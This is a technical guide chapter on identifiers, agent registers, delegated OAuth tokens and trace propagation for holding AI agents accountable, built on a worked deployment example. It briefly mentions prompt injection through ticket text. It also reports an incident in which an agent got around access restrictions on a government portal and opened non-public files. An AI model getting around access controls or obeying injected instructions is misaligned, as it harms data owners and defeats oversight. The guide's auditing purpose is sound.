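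An agent's behaviour also depends on more than its model. Hagar used TRACE to ask six models about the 2026 US midterm elections, in 3,000 trials with fixed search results. Some trials added a memory, a one-sentence stored note naming a publisher the user liked to read. This raised the share of answers that cited the publisher among their first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. The experiment measured citations, so the figures do not carry over to an agent that edits code. But someone who had recorded only the question and the model could not have explained the difference.

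The payments-platform team should therefore store these beside the identifiers for each run:

- **The system prompt**, meaning the standing instructions to the model. A hash is enough in each entry. This is a short value calculated from a text, and in practice any edit produces a different one. The team must also keep a copy of the text for every hash, since a hash alone can show that two prompts differed but not how.
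- **The tool definitions.** Studies that Hagar cites found that a longer or more favourable description can make a model choose a tool more often. OpenTelemetry advises against recording full definitions by default because they can be large, so a hash is useful here too.
- **The permissions in force.** A reviewer who asks whether release-helper was allowed to deploy at 14:11 needs the permissions as they stood then. None of OpenTelemetry's fields for generative AI holds them, so the team has to add one for the version of its policy.
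- **Any memory and the version of the harness.** TRACE logs which memories the harness selected and how it inserted them into the context. It also fixes the harness at a single release.

The version number should change only when the team makes what it considers a new release, while the hashes capture every edit to the text that the model received. Case's main example is a version field that increases with every edit to a text, and so separates records that the organisation regards as concerning the same rule. Similarly, if release-helper's version rose whenever someone corrected a comment in its code, a search for 2.8.0 would miss runs that the team considers identical.

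### Names, random values and time order

The record should include a readable name, such as "release-helper", as a label beside an ID that never changes. People can remember a readable name and say it in a meeting, but it makes a poor identifier because teams rename things and choose names that others have used.

Field names need the same care. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal for the widely used website system Drupal, describes improvised prefixes that mark which calls belong together. Nobody was responsible for the convention, so the developers of every dashboard had to work out the grouping again, and no existing tool read the newest prefix. The proposal would instead use OpenTelemetry's standard field for identifying a conversation.

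Standard names can change too. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had "Development" status. A team that adopts them should record which version it used and put its own additions under a separate prefix.

Most teams can use universally unique identifiers (UUIDs) for the identifier values. *Universally Unique IDentifiers (UUIDs)* (Davis, Peabody and Leach, 2024) defines the 128-bit format. Any machine can generate a UUID without getting it from a central authority. In version 4, six bits mark the format and the other 122 are random. Version 7 begins with a 48-bit timestamp in milliseconds and fills most of the remaining space with random bits.

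Length matters because the risk of a duplicate depends on the number of pairs, which grows much faster than the number of runs. With *n* runs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has one chance in 2^*b* of matching if the identifiers have *b* random bits. For 100,000 runs and 32 random bits, the sum is:

```
pairs of runs           100,000 × 99,999 / 2     ≈ 5.0 billion
possible identifiers    2^32                     ≈ 4.3 billion
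expected collisions     5.0 / 4.3                ≈ 1.16
chance of at least one  1 − e^(−1.16)            ≈ 69%
```

The team should expect about 1.2 collisions in 100,000 runs, with a 69 percent chance of at least one. At 10,000 runs the chance is only about 1 percent, so a scheme that looks safe in a trial can fail within the first year. A collision would mix the entries of two runs, and release-helper might appear to have made a change that another agent made. The expected number of collisions in 100,000 runs becomes negligible with 128 random bits (about 1.5 × 10^−29) or with the 122 random bits of a version 4 UUID (below 10^−27).

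Shortening a version 4 UUID to its first eight characters to fit a screen leaves only 32 bits. Shortening a version 7 UUID this way is worse, because its first eight characters hold only the leading part of the timestamp. They change about once every 66 seconds, so all runs that start within that interval get the same short form. People may display a short form, but the stored record needs the full value.

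Version 7 UUIDs suit runs, requests and tool calls inside the company, because they sort roughly by creation time and databases generally handle ordered values efficiently. They also reveal when the harness created them, so version 4 is preferable for identifiers that go to outsiders. The record still needs a separate time field, since a machine with a wrong clock will produce version 7 values in the wrong order. Neither version should work as a password, so someone who learns a run ID from a screenshot should not gain access to the run.

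### Why the harness should assign them

A language model can produce text that looks like a UUID, but it can't reliably generate new ones. It may repeat an ID from earlier in the context or from an example in a manual, or get one character wrong in a long string. There is also a security risk, because a ticket could contain a hidden instruction to record the work under another run's ID, and the model might follow it.

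Ordinary code has none of these weaknesses. In DuploCloud's example, the application creates the run ID before it calls the agent, so a run that fails before the model produces any output still has an identifier. The harness can also tell a resent call from a new one, which the model may be unable to do from the text in its context. TRACE also hides its logging component from the agent.

TianPan.co recommends generating instance IDs in a single, tested function within the harness. If each part of the code generates its own IDs, one part will eventually treat a retry as a new agent. The model can see an identifier where it needs one, for instance to comment on the ticket, but the harness should fill in the record from its own copy.

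### From internal labels to IDs for AI systems

An identifier from the company's own harness means little to anyone outside the company. A bank that receives a payment instruction from an unfamiliar agent can't tell which system sent it or whom to call if something goes wrong, and an attacker can copy any name the agent gives.

*IDs for AI Systems* expanded earlier suggestions into a full proposal for this wider setting. Chan and colleagues compare an AI system's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that particular plane's maintenance and incident history. Their ID contains a set of attributes and an identifier, which has one part for the system and one for the instance. The attributes they tentatively suggest are a document describing the system, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of the instances that it started or that started it.

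In one of their scenarios, a user sets up an agent, which creates sub-agents at several providers to make scam calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call, and investigators follow the parent links from those IDs to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might get the same result from internet addresses, with more time and effort, and that the fraudster could choose a provider that issues no IDs.

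The ID also has to be hard to fake. Someone might alter it while it is being sent, invent one in another organisation's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Encryption in transit and digital signatures address much of this, but if they fail, an innocent user could be accused because of a stolen ID. Chan and colleagues therefore say that IDs should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation.

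The paper itself raises privacy objections to agent IDs. An ID can expose someone even if it contains no name, because the times and details of an agent's activity may be enough to work out who is behind it. The provider may keep a database linking IDs to accounts, which a thief could steal or a government could demand. Businesses could track an ID across services, much as they track cookies across websites, and use what they learn to influence the agent or rank its user. If people refuse an ID, other agents might not deal with theirs. For these reasons the paper recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

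Governments and companies have since taken up parts of the idea. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator has called for a central platform for registering agents, and that a Chinese standards committee is working on identifiers for both agent packages and instances. These correspond roughly to release-helper's version and the copy that worked for Maria. Singapore's guidance on agents asks organisations to extend identity management to them, and Google and Alibaba sell identity services for agents on their cloud platforms. Still, no technical standard covers delegation from beginning to end, according to *AI Identity*, and some agents exist too briefly for a permanent credential to be practical.

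*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), written by the builders of a national identity system for agents in China, gives the most direct answer to the privacy objection. The design ties each agent to a verified person or organisation without telling businesses who that is. The Ministry of Public Security knows the person's identity but not the agent, and the State Information Center knows the agent's pseudonymous link but not the identity. An authority has to compel both to find out who is behind an agent.

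He and colleagues acknowledge that the separation depends on institutions and not on cryptography, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. An agent can identify itself once per session, at every call or with every message. More frequent proof ties more actions to the agent, but the same identifier then lets a service link more of its activity over time. The system asks for proof at each call where a service requires accountability. The paper appeared before the planned launch in the third quarter of 2026 and reports no measurements from use.

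The payments-platform team faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale. A stable user ID on every request produces a fairly detailed account of Maria's working day. The team can log only usr-2087 and limit who may look up the name, but anyone with access to both the logs and the lookup can still link the activity to Maria.

### The identifiers for OPS-412

The identifiers below belong to the run that changed the retry timeout. Short endings such as "7c1e" replace full UUIDs and hashes for readability. The owner, credential, trace context and commit need their own fields.

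```
agent_id              agt-31           name: release-helper
agent_version         2.8.0
instance_id           ins-5d20
parent_instance_id    none
user_id               usr-2087         Maria Ochoa, in the directory
task_id               OPS-412
session_id            ses-b614
request_id            req-90ce
run_id                run-7c1e

tool calls
  call-a1             tickets/read_ticket      attempt 1
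  call-a2             repository/edit_file     attempt 1
  call-a3             payments-ci/run_tests    attempt 1
  call-a4             payments-ci/deploy       attempt 1

versions in force
  model_requested     example-model
  model_reported      example-model-2026-08-14
  system_prompt       hash 4be1
  tool_definitions    hash c907
  permissions         policy 17
  memory              none
  harness             3.4.1
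```

"None" in the parent field means that Maria's request started release-helper directly. When Maria asks an hour later whether the change has gone out, the harness creates new request and run IDs and keeps the agent, instance, session, user and task IDs. If a colleague takes over the ticket the following week in a new conversation, only agt-31 and OPS-412 are certain to stay the same.

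## Recording who owns the agent and for whom it acts

The identifiers for OPS-412 include only one person, Maria Ochoa (usr-2087). On the morning of the double charges, a support manager looking in the record for someone to call would presumably call her. Maria can explain what she asked for, but she can't withdraw release-helper's permission to deploy, and she may not know whether anyone checked the change before it went out.

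### Four roles in one deployment

Many logs have a single field called "user" or "account". For the deployment at 14:11, at least four parties could go in it.

| Role | In OPS-412 | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Maria Ochoa | Ask for the right change and state any limits on it |
| Approver | Should be a member of payments-platform, but the record has no name | Read this particular change before it goes out |
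| Owner of the agent | The payments-platform team | Set the agent's permissions and checks, and stop it if necessary |
| Operator of the tool | The build-systems team, which runs payments-ci | Check who is calling and keep the tool's own log |

An investigator would ask each of them different questions. Maria can say why she wanted a shorter timeout and whether she knew that the program resends a charge when the timeout expires. An approver could say what they read and what they accepted without checking. The payments-platform team has to explain why its checks allowed the deployment without a recorded approval. The build-systems team can look up what payments-ci actually installed, and may be able to reverse it.

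One person can hold two roles. If Maria belonged to payments-platform, she might approve her own request, which some teams allow for small changes. A reviewer could tell that she had done so if usr-2087 appeared in two separate fields, but couldn't tell from a single field whether a second person was involved.

The approver's ID should come from the login used to approve. An Infosecurity Magazine article on the evidence companies need about their agents recommends that a policy layer outside the model make and record each authorization decision, along with the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. The gate in front of release-helper's deploy tool could do this.

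The tool's operator may work for another organisation, and someone then has to know how to contact that organisation. Infosecurity Magazine describes an OpenAI agent that was researching government spending on medicines, met access restrictions on an Australian government portal, found a way around them and opened non-public files. This happened on 18 June 2026, but Services Australia, a government agency, did not receive notice until 10 September, twelve weeks later. The article doesn't attribute the delay to a missing contact. Still, a team can easily record a contact for each outside tool when it connects the tool, which is better than looking for one after an incident.

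### The agent register

The owner belongs in the agent register, which the company keeps outside any single agent's logs. Infosecurity Magazine asks for a unique identity, a named owner, a record of who approved the agent, and a link to its credentials. A usable entry needs somewhat more:

```
agent_id             agt-31
name                 release-helper
purpose              edit and deploy payments configuration
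status               active
owner_team           payments-platform
accountable_person   usr-1140
deputy               usr-1206
who_can_suspend      payments-platform on-call, security on-call
credential           client agt-31
permissions          policy 17
current_version      2.8.0
may_start            test-runner sub-agents
entry_requested_by   usr-1140
entry_confirmed_by   usr-0415
next_review          2026-12-01
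```

The entry names both a team and one of its members because the team can answer calls at night, while the member has to make sure that somebody reviews the permissions. A reviewer can compare the agent's behaviour with the purpose field. If release-helper began editing customer accounts, the entry would show that nobody had registered it for that work.

A member of the future owning team should request the entry, and an administrator from outside the team should confirm it after checking that the accountable person has agreed. This prevents anyone from registering an agent in a colleague's name. No agent should be able to create or edit an entry, including its own. The company can enforce registration by having its login service issue credentials only to registered agents. An agent that uses an employee's token bypasses this check because it doesn't need its own credential.

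A short-lived agent may do one task and shut itself down long before anyone suspects a problem, so investigators depend on what the organisation saved while it was running, a column in SC Media points out. The column recommends keeping the agent's whole history, including who created it, which permissions it received or inherited, whether it started other agents and when it ended. Registering every forty-second instance of test-runner separately would clutter the register. The team can instead register test-runner once, as a kind of agent with an owner and a set of permissions, and let the harness record when each instance starts and ends.

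The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026) in October. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents to monitor and manage them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the publication contains 20 brief case studies, creates no new requirements and does not prescribe a single model. A payments company can therefore cite the FCA as a reason to keep an inventory, but it has to choose the fields itself.

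The FCA also found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for what. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, these firms had no clear way to escalate problems when risks emerged, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. The finding covers AI tools generally, and the article does not give the number of firms involved. In a survey that the FCA and the Bank of England published on 26 October, 80 percent of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had already deployed agents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Most of those agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The firms that took part may differ from the rest of the sector.

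### When the owner leaves or the team changes

When an employee leaves, a company normally closes the account and collects the laptop. The SC Media column adds questions about whether the person created any agents, whether those agents are still running and should be, and whether anyone knows they exist. Shutting them all down could stop a process the business depends on, but leaving them alone could let an agent nobody knows about keep its access to sensitive systems.

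With a register, the company can do something in between. When usr-1140's account closes, the personnel system flags every entry that lists that user as the accountable person, and the deputy takes over at once. If the team has not named a successor within, say, ten working days, release-helper loses its permission to deploy but can still read tickets, which gives the team a practical reason to name one.

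A reorganisation is often harder to handle, because nobody has left and each team may assume that the other one has the agent. The old team should remain the owner until the new team accepts the agent in the register. Someone will still enter a transfer late now and then. Suppose Maria's deployment took place on 15 September 2026 and a new team, payments-core, took over release-helper on 1 October, but nobody updated the register until the 9th:

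```
agt-31, owner history
owner_team          person      in effect from   entered on
payments-platform   usr-1140    2026-03-02       2026-03-02
payments-core       usr-1322    2026-10-01       2026-10-09
```

A reviewer investigating a complaint in November needs both rows. Payments-core has to fix the agent, but only payments-platform can explain why release-helper could deploy on 15 September without a recorded approval. If the register had overwritten the old team's name, the reviewer would have asked payments-core about a decision its members never made.

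The "entered on" date also shows which team the register listed as owner at a given time. Someone who raised an alarm on 5 October would have found payments-platform in the register and called that team. Without the "entered on" column, the call would later look like the caller's mistake.

The harness should also copy the owner's identity into the record of each run, so that reviewers can still find it if someone damages or replaces the register. If the run record and the register disagree, the reviewer knows that the discrepancy needs explaining.

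### What the receiving system can log

Release-helper has to prove its identity to payments-ci before it can deploy. It does this with a credential, often a token, which is a string that a login service issues and that the receiving system can check. There are three common arrangements, and each leaves the build-systems team with a different log line:

```
Maria's own token
  14:11:47  deploy  payments, production  user=usr-2087

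a shared service account
  14:11:47  deploy  payments, production  user=svc-automation

release-helper's own credential, carrying a delegation from Maria
  14:11:47  deploy  payments, production  user=usr-2087  actor=agt-31
```

If the agent uses Maria's own token, nothing in the payments-ci log shows that an agent was involved. The agent can also do anything Maria can do, including things unrelated to payments. To cut off the agent, the company has to cancel Maria's tokens, which interrupts her other work.

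A shared service account is an improvement because it shows that an automated process made the call, but it doesn't identify Maria or the particular agent. The shared credential in the OpenAI incident had the same weakness. In an emergency, disabling svc-automation to stop release-helper would also stop every other job that uses the account.

The line with a delegation contains both Maria and release-helper, and the company can disable agt-31 without affecting anyone else. But the line lacks the run, the ticket and the approver, and it depends on payments-ci writing the actor to its log. Many older systems were built to record one user per call, and if payments-ci discards the actor, its log line will be identical to the one left by Maria's own token. The payments-platform team should therefore ask the build-systems team for a log line from a trial deployment.

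An agent can also use its own credential without delegation. This identifies release-helper but not Maria, so it suits scheduled jobs better than work someone requested. If the team instead runs a nightly deployment job on the token of the engineer who set it up, that engineer will appear to make every deployment, possibly for years.

There is little evidence on how often companies can distinguish human from AI agent activity. According to SC Media, more than two-thirds of the organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance study said they could not do so clearly. The column gives neither the number of respondents nor the study's sponsor, and a sponsor that sells identity software would have an interest in the result. The respondents were also judging themselves, and it is unclear how a company would answer if it had no trouble in its code repository but a great deal in its email. The figure is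 a good reason for a team to check its own logs, but it can't support an estimate for companies in general.

### A delegated token, field by field

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to another service. One of its extensions, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), lets a program trade the tokens it holds for a new one. It predates today's AI agents but suits them fairly well.

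To deploy, the harness sends the company's login service a subject token, which represents Maria, and an actor token, which represents release-helper. It also specifies the service it will call and the access it needs. If its rules allow the combination, the login service returns a new token with Maria as the subject and release-helper as the actor. The model doesn't need access to any of these tokens.

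Payments-ci then has to call the production platform to install the change, so it makes an exchange of its own. It presents the token it received from release-helper as the subject token and its own token as the actor token. The production platform receives a signed token with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://production.example.com",
  "sub": "usr-2087",
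  "scope": "deploy:payments",
  "iat": 1789481509,
  "exp": 1789481809,
  "jti": "tok-58f2",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-ci",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agt-31"
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, the login service that signed the token |
| `aud` | The audience, the service that should accept it |
| `sub` | The subject, the person on whose behalf the call takes place |
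| `scope` | What the holder may do |
| `iat` and `exp` | The times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970; here 14:11:49 and 14:16:49 UTC |
| `jti` | The token's own identifier |
| outer `act` | The current actor, which is making this call |
| inner `act` | The previous actor, which called the current one |

A reader can follow the chain in order by starting with Maria in `sub`, then reading from the innermost `act` outwards. Maria asked release-helper, which called payments-ci, which called the production platform. Each further exchange can add another layer on the outside.

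RFC 8693 requires the production platform to base its access decisions on the top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors in this history as information only. Refusing the deployment because agt-31 appears in the inner `act` would therefore violate the standard. If the company wants to keep agents away from production on Friday evenings, payments-ci has to apply the rule when release-helper calls it, or the login service has to refuse the exchange.

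The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token has Maria as its subject and no actor. The receiving system then gets the same information it would get from Maria's own token. A team that has implemented token exchange may therefore have added nothing to its records about who acted. The quickest way to check is to decode a token from a trial run and look for `act`.

The scope needs a similar check. Maria may have permission to deploy any of the company's services, while release-helper should deploy only payments. The login service should grant only the permissions they share, but RFC 8693 leaves that policy to whoever runs the service. Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent's authority should also match its current task. By that standard, release-helper would have no permission to deploy while answering Maria's question about whether the change had gone out.

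A valid token shows that the login service allowed release-helper to act for Maria, but not that Maria wanted this deployment. If someone had hidden an instruction in the ticket and the model's output had followed it, the harness would have obtained the same token. The request ID and the saved message are still needed to find out what she asked for. Logs should hold the token's identifier and relevant fields, but never the token itself, because anyone who copied the token could use it until it expired.

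### How far the standards have got

Token exchange works most easily when everyone involved uses the same login service. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South and colleagues (2025) consider existing standards adequate for simple agents inside one organisation. They see gaps where agents work across organisations, keep running after the user has left, or delegate their authority to other agents. They also favour explicit delegation over letting an agent impersonate its user.

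Two proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, address parts of this. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, a working group draft in 2025, combines token exchange with a signed grant that another organisation's login service can accept. With this, release-helper could call a supplier's system without Maria needing an account there. *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, which individual contributors submitted in 2025, would identify the specific agent when the user gives consent. Maria would then agree to release-helper acting for her, a step that RFC 8693 does not require.

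The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage in February 2026, when it asked for comments on a concept paper about applying existing identity standards, such as OAuth, to software and AI agents. The paper proposes a project and doesn't give teams a standard to implement. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps that need filling to support their recommended controls. The FCA plans a framework for agents in finance that would cover agent identity and delegated authority, but according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), it has given no further detail.

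The payments-platform team doesn't need to wait for any of this, because Maria, release-helper and payments-ci all use the same company's login service. Keeping the subject and the actors in separate fields of the team's log would be sensible, so that a later change of token format affects only the code that reads the token.

### Blame without control

A named owner may be blamed for something they could not have prevented. The person behind usr-1140 did not ask for a shorter timeout, did not produce the model's output and does not run payments-ci. If theirs is the only name in the register, an investigation may stop with them and overlook the others involved. According to SC Media's column, the human owner remains accountable for what the agent is allowed to do and for the actions it takes. Accountability for permissions is reasonable, since the owner sets them, but accountability for actions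 asks a good deal of someone who sees few of them before they happen.

Recording four roles helps direct each question to someone who can answer it. If nobody approved the deployment, payments-platform has to answer for the gate that let it through. If a colleague reviewed and approved the change, they have to explain why a five-second timeout seemed safe. Neither finding would show that the timeout caused the double charges.

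The owner also needs the authority to control the agent. According to Mondaq's summary, the FCA expects senior managers to understand a model well enough to oversee and challenge it, but not to master its technical detail. It also wants compliance, risk and audit staff to have the authority to intervene. For release-helper, the accountable person should at least be able to narrow the permissions, refuse a new version and suspend the agent without asking another department. A reviewer can test this by asking usr-1140 to suspend release-helper at a quiet time. If usr-1140 needs someone else's approval, either the register names the wrong person or that person has too little authority.

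Formal power can still be worthless if the owner has no time to use it. Someone accountable for sixty agents will probably confirm every quarterly review without reading it, and Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA warns against human oversight becoming this sort of box-ticking. A company can search its register for people with too many entries, although the right limit depends on what the agents do, since one agent that deploys payment code may need more attention than thirty that summarise documents.

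Some things will always be outside the owner's control. If the provider changes the model behind release-helper, the payments-platform team can test the new behaviour and decide whether to keep using it, but it can't undo the change. Mondaq reports that the FCA recommends firms consider contractual rights to advance notice of such updates. If usr-1140 has no such notice and no time to test, it would be unfair to hold them personally responsible for the new behaviour. Someone more senior probably decided to depend on that provider, and the register could record that person's name too.

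## Carrying identifiers across tools, agents and organisations

With a delegated token, the payments-ci log shows that release-helper deployed payments for Maria Ochoa at 14:11:47, but it doesn't show which run made the call. If Maria had two conversations with release-helper that afternoon, the build-systems team would have to guess from the times which one led to the deployment. The harness has the run ID, but payments-ci can log it only if the harness sends it with the call.

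Trace context helps carry identifiers across tools, agents and organisations. Its usual format comes from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard that defines `traceparent`, a short line of text that a program adds to the headers of each web request it makes.

### A traceparent header, part by part

When Maria sends her message, the chat page might attach this header:

```
traceparent: 00-6b1f0c92d47e4a358e21c5d90ab73f64-3a9d5e7710c24b86-01
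```

| Part | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `00` | version | The version of the format |
| `6b1f...3f64` | trace-id | 32 hexadecimal digits that identify the whole trace |
| `3a9d5e7710c24b86` | parent-id | 16 digits that identify the caller's current span |
| `01` | trace-flags | The last bit shows whether the caller may have recorded its part |

The harness receives the header, keeps the trace ID and opens a new span with 3a9d5e7710c24b86 as the parent. When the harness calls another service, it sends the same trace ID but replaces the parent ID with the ID of its current span. A service that receives no header starts a new trace with a new trace ID.

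The W3C standard requires a receiver to ignore the header if the parent ID is invalid, for instance because it contains capital letters. *Observability in Agentic Networking*, Kube Agentic Networking's proposal for tracing agents on the Kubernetes platform, includes examples with invalid parent IDs, which have eight digits instead of 16. If a team copied that format, each receiving service would start a separate trace, probably without an error message.

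A second header, `tracestate`, holds up to 32 entries for the private use of tracing products, which helps when two companies' products record parts of the same trace. Application data such as ticket numbers should not go in `tracestate`, but it can travel in a third header, `baggage`, which holds named values that each service passes on to the next.

### Following OPS-412 to production

Suppose that release-helper hands the tests for OPS-412 to its sub-agent, test-runner. Every call in the run then has the same trace ID, and only the parent ID changes:

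```
caller           receiver               parent-id sent
chat page        harness                3a9d5e7710c24b86
harness          model provider         c0417be29f5d6a13
harness          repository server      58e2a90d4c7b13f6
harness          test-runner            e7306fd1825ca94b
test-runner      payments-ci (tests)    1bc85d40f6a2973e
harness          payments-ci (deploy)   94f2d7a61e0b385c
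payments-ci      production platform    2d6ea81394c0f75b
```

An investigator can work backwards from the production platform. The parent of the platform's span is 2d6ea81394c0f75b, a span in payments-ci. That span's parent is 94f2d7a61e0b385c, the deploy call in the harness. The chat page's span for Maria's message is two steps further up. This works only if each system stores its spans somewhere the investigator can search.

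The model provider is an exception because it is unlikely to share its internal spans with customers. The harness can still record a span around the model call and store the response ID the provider returns. If the payments-platform team later needs to ask the provider about that call, both can search for that ID.

If test-runner runs inside the same program as release-helper, the tracing library keeps the context in memory rather than passing it in a header. The harness has to open the sub-agent's span while the parent's context is still active. Work that the harness moves to another thread can still lose the context.

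### Standard names for the spans

`traceparent` connects spans but doesn't describe them. To describe them, OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define standard names for operations and for the fields on each span, called attributes.

A `create_agent` span records the setup of an agent, usually at a remote service, so a harness that runs release-helper itself wouldn't normally record one. An `invoke_agent` span covers one call to an agent, and an `execute_tool` span covers one tool call. OpenTelemetry recommends including the agent's name in the names of `create_agent` and `invoke_agent` spans, as in "invoke_agent release-helper". It marks an `invoke_agent` span as CLIENT if the agent usually runs in a different process from its caller, and allows INTERNAL if they share one, so an investigator can tell whether to expect another system's records.

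With the ticket lookup and most of the model calls left out, the run looks like this:

```
POST /chat                                 chat page
└── invoke_agent release-helper            harness
    ├── chat example-model                 harness
    ├── execute_tool edit_file             harness
    │   └── tools/call edit_file           repository server
    ├── invoke_agent test-runner           harness
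    │   └── execute_tool run_tests         test-runner
    │       └── tools/call run_tests       payments-ci
    └── execute_tool deploy                harness
        └── tools/call deploy              payments-ci
            └── install payments           production platform
```

The five kinds of identifier the team chose for OPS-412 only partly fit the conventions. The table also includes the session and the tool call, which have their own attributes.

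| Identifier | Value | Standard attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | agt-31 | `gen_ai.agent.id` |
| User | usr-2087 | None in the generative AI list |
| Tool | payments-ci/deploy | `gen_ai.tool.name`, for the name "deploy" |
| Task | OPS-412 | None |
| Request | req-90ce | None |
| Session | ses-b614 | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Tool call | call-a4 | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` |

The list also lacks attributes for the owner, the run and the approver. Its `gen_ai.workflow.name` attribute is poorly suited to identifying a task, because OpenTelemetry's examples are general names such as "customer_support_pipeline", which every ticket in the same workflow would share. The trace ID is also a poor substitute for the request ID, because a dropped header can split one request into several traces.

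The team therefore has to add attributes under its own prefix:

```
execute_tool deploy
  gen_ai.operation.name     execute_tool
  gen_ai.agent.id           agt-31
  gen_ai.conversation.id    ses-b614
  gen_ai.tool.name          deploy
  gen_ai.tool.call.id       call-a4
  example.tool_id           payments-ci/deploy
  example.run_id            run-7c1e
  example.request_id        req-90ce
  example.task_id           OPS-412
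  example.user_id           usr-2087
  example.owner_team        payments-platform
```

The harness should write these values on every span it creates, because a span doesn't inherit its parent's attributes. Otherwise, a search for OPS-412 would find the top of the tree and miss the deployment.

Permission checks are another gap, and Kube Agentic Networking proposes attributes for them. In its example, an agent tries to delete a customer's data and a gateway refuses. The gateway's record contains a child span for the rule behind the refusal, with `event.action` set to "deny" and `event.outcome` set to "success", meaning the check itself worked. The agent's own span for the tool call has the status "OK", although the gateway returned an error. Someone who saw only the agent's part of the trace might conclude that the agent had deleted the data.

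### Whether the conventions are stable

Shah (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* on 22 June that the project had released a stable version. If that were true, a team could build on the field names without expecting them to change.

The project's own repository contradicts this report. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) says that the repository labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August 2026, two months after Shah's article. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that emits these fields and would presumably welcome a stable standard. Shah's sample code also casts doubt on the report, since it uses `gen_ai.system` and `gen_ai.prompt`, which OpenTelemetry lists as deprecated.

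Some of the confusion may come from the project's move of the conventions to a separate repository in mid-2026. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* states that the project no longer maintains the old page. Wang explains that the old definitions are marked as deprecated because they were moved, not abandoned.

Attribute names have changed often enough to cause problems. Version 1.37 of the conventions, for example, replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` (Greptime, 2026). If the harness uses the new name and an older library in test-runner uses the old one, a search on either will return only part of the run. Teams can translate names in the program that collects the telemetry, before the data is stored. Honeycomb, which sells an observability service, describes doing this for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which already sets some of the standard attributes.

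### Calls to tools through MCP

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for messages between agent software and tool servers. MCP messages can travel over HTTP, but they can also pass directly between two programs on one machine, without HTTP headers. OpenObserve explains that MCP therefore carries trace context inside the message, in a field called `_meta`.

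The call that deployed the timeout change might look like this, with the protocol's own version fields left out:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 9,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "deploy",
    "arguments": { "service": "payments", "target": "production" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-6b1f0c92d47e4a358e21c5d90ab73f64-94f2d7a61e0b385c-01",
      "com.example/run_id": "run-7c1e",
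      "com.example/tool_call_id": "call-a4"
    }
  }
}
```

The last two entries are explicit correlation keys, which the team adds so that payments-ci can log the run and the tool call by name. Their prefix avoids clashes with other people's keys. `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` are exceptions to the prefix convention of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). SEP-414, the accepted MCP proposal that documents them, explains that the trace would break if one library wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` and another looked for `traceparent`.

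A tool server can follow the MCP specification of July 2026 and still ignore `traceparent`, so the payments-platform team has to ask for trace context support. The specification's changelog lists trace context under minor changes, as documentation of a convention (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and SEP-414 describes what the keys look like *when* a program sends them. An article on DZone states that the specification mandates support, but the changelog doesn't back that claim.

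Support for trace context also varies between library versions. According to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, version 2 of the official `mcp` package passes trace context automatically, while version 1 needs patches to the package's internals on the server side. The tracing that Kludex (2026) added to the Python library recorded nothing by default until the user configured a tracing system, so installing the newer package is not enough to record traces.

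A gateway between the harness and payments-ci adds another problem, because it may read only the HTTP headers and not the message itself. Kube Agentic Networking's examples put `traceparent` in the headers of an MCP call, not in `_meta`. The harness can send it in both places. If the gateway then updates only the header, its span and the payments-ci span will be in the same trace, but they may appear as siblings instead of parent and child.

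### Calls between agents

Agent2Agent (A2A), the best-known protocol for calling an agent that runs as a separate service, uses ordinary web requests. Under its guidance, both sides "SHOULD" take part in tracing and pass the trace context in standard HTTP headers. In a specification, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, so implementers may do otherwise.

Implementations differ in where they put the trace context. AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents* describes a framework that sends `traceparent` as an HTTP header, whereas Splunk's observability product puts the context in the metadata of the A2A message. If an agent that uses one method calls an agent that uses the other, the trace may split even though both support tracing. A single trial call between the two agents will show whether this happens.

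These methods assume that someone can search both sides' records. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an alternative in which the remote agent returns a list of its steps with its answer. Each step is a call to a tool or to another agent, and the called agent's own list can be nested inside the caller's. This would suit a supplier that won't open its logs to customers. But the list is the supplier's own account, so release-helper's harness should label it as the supplier's statement and keep it separate from the spans the harness recorded itself.

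### Where the chain breaks

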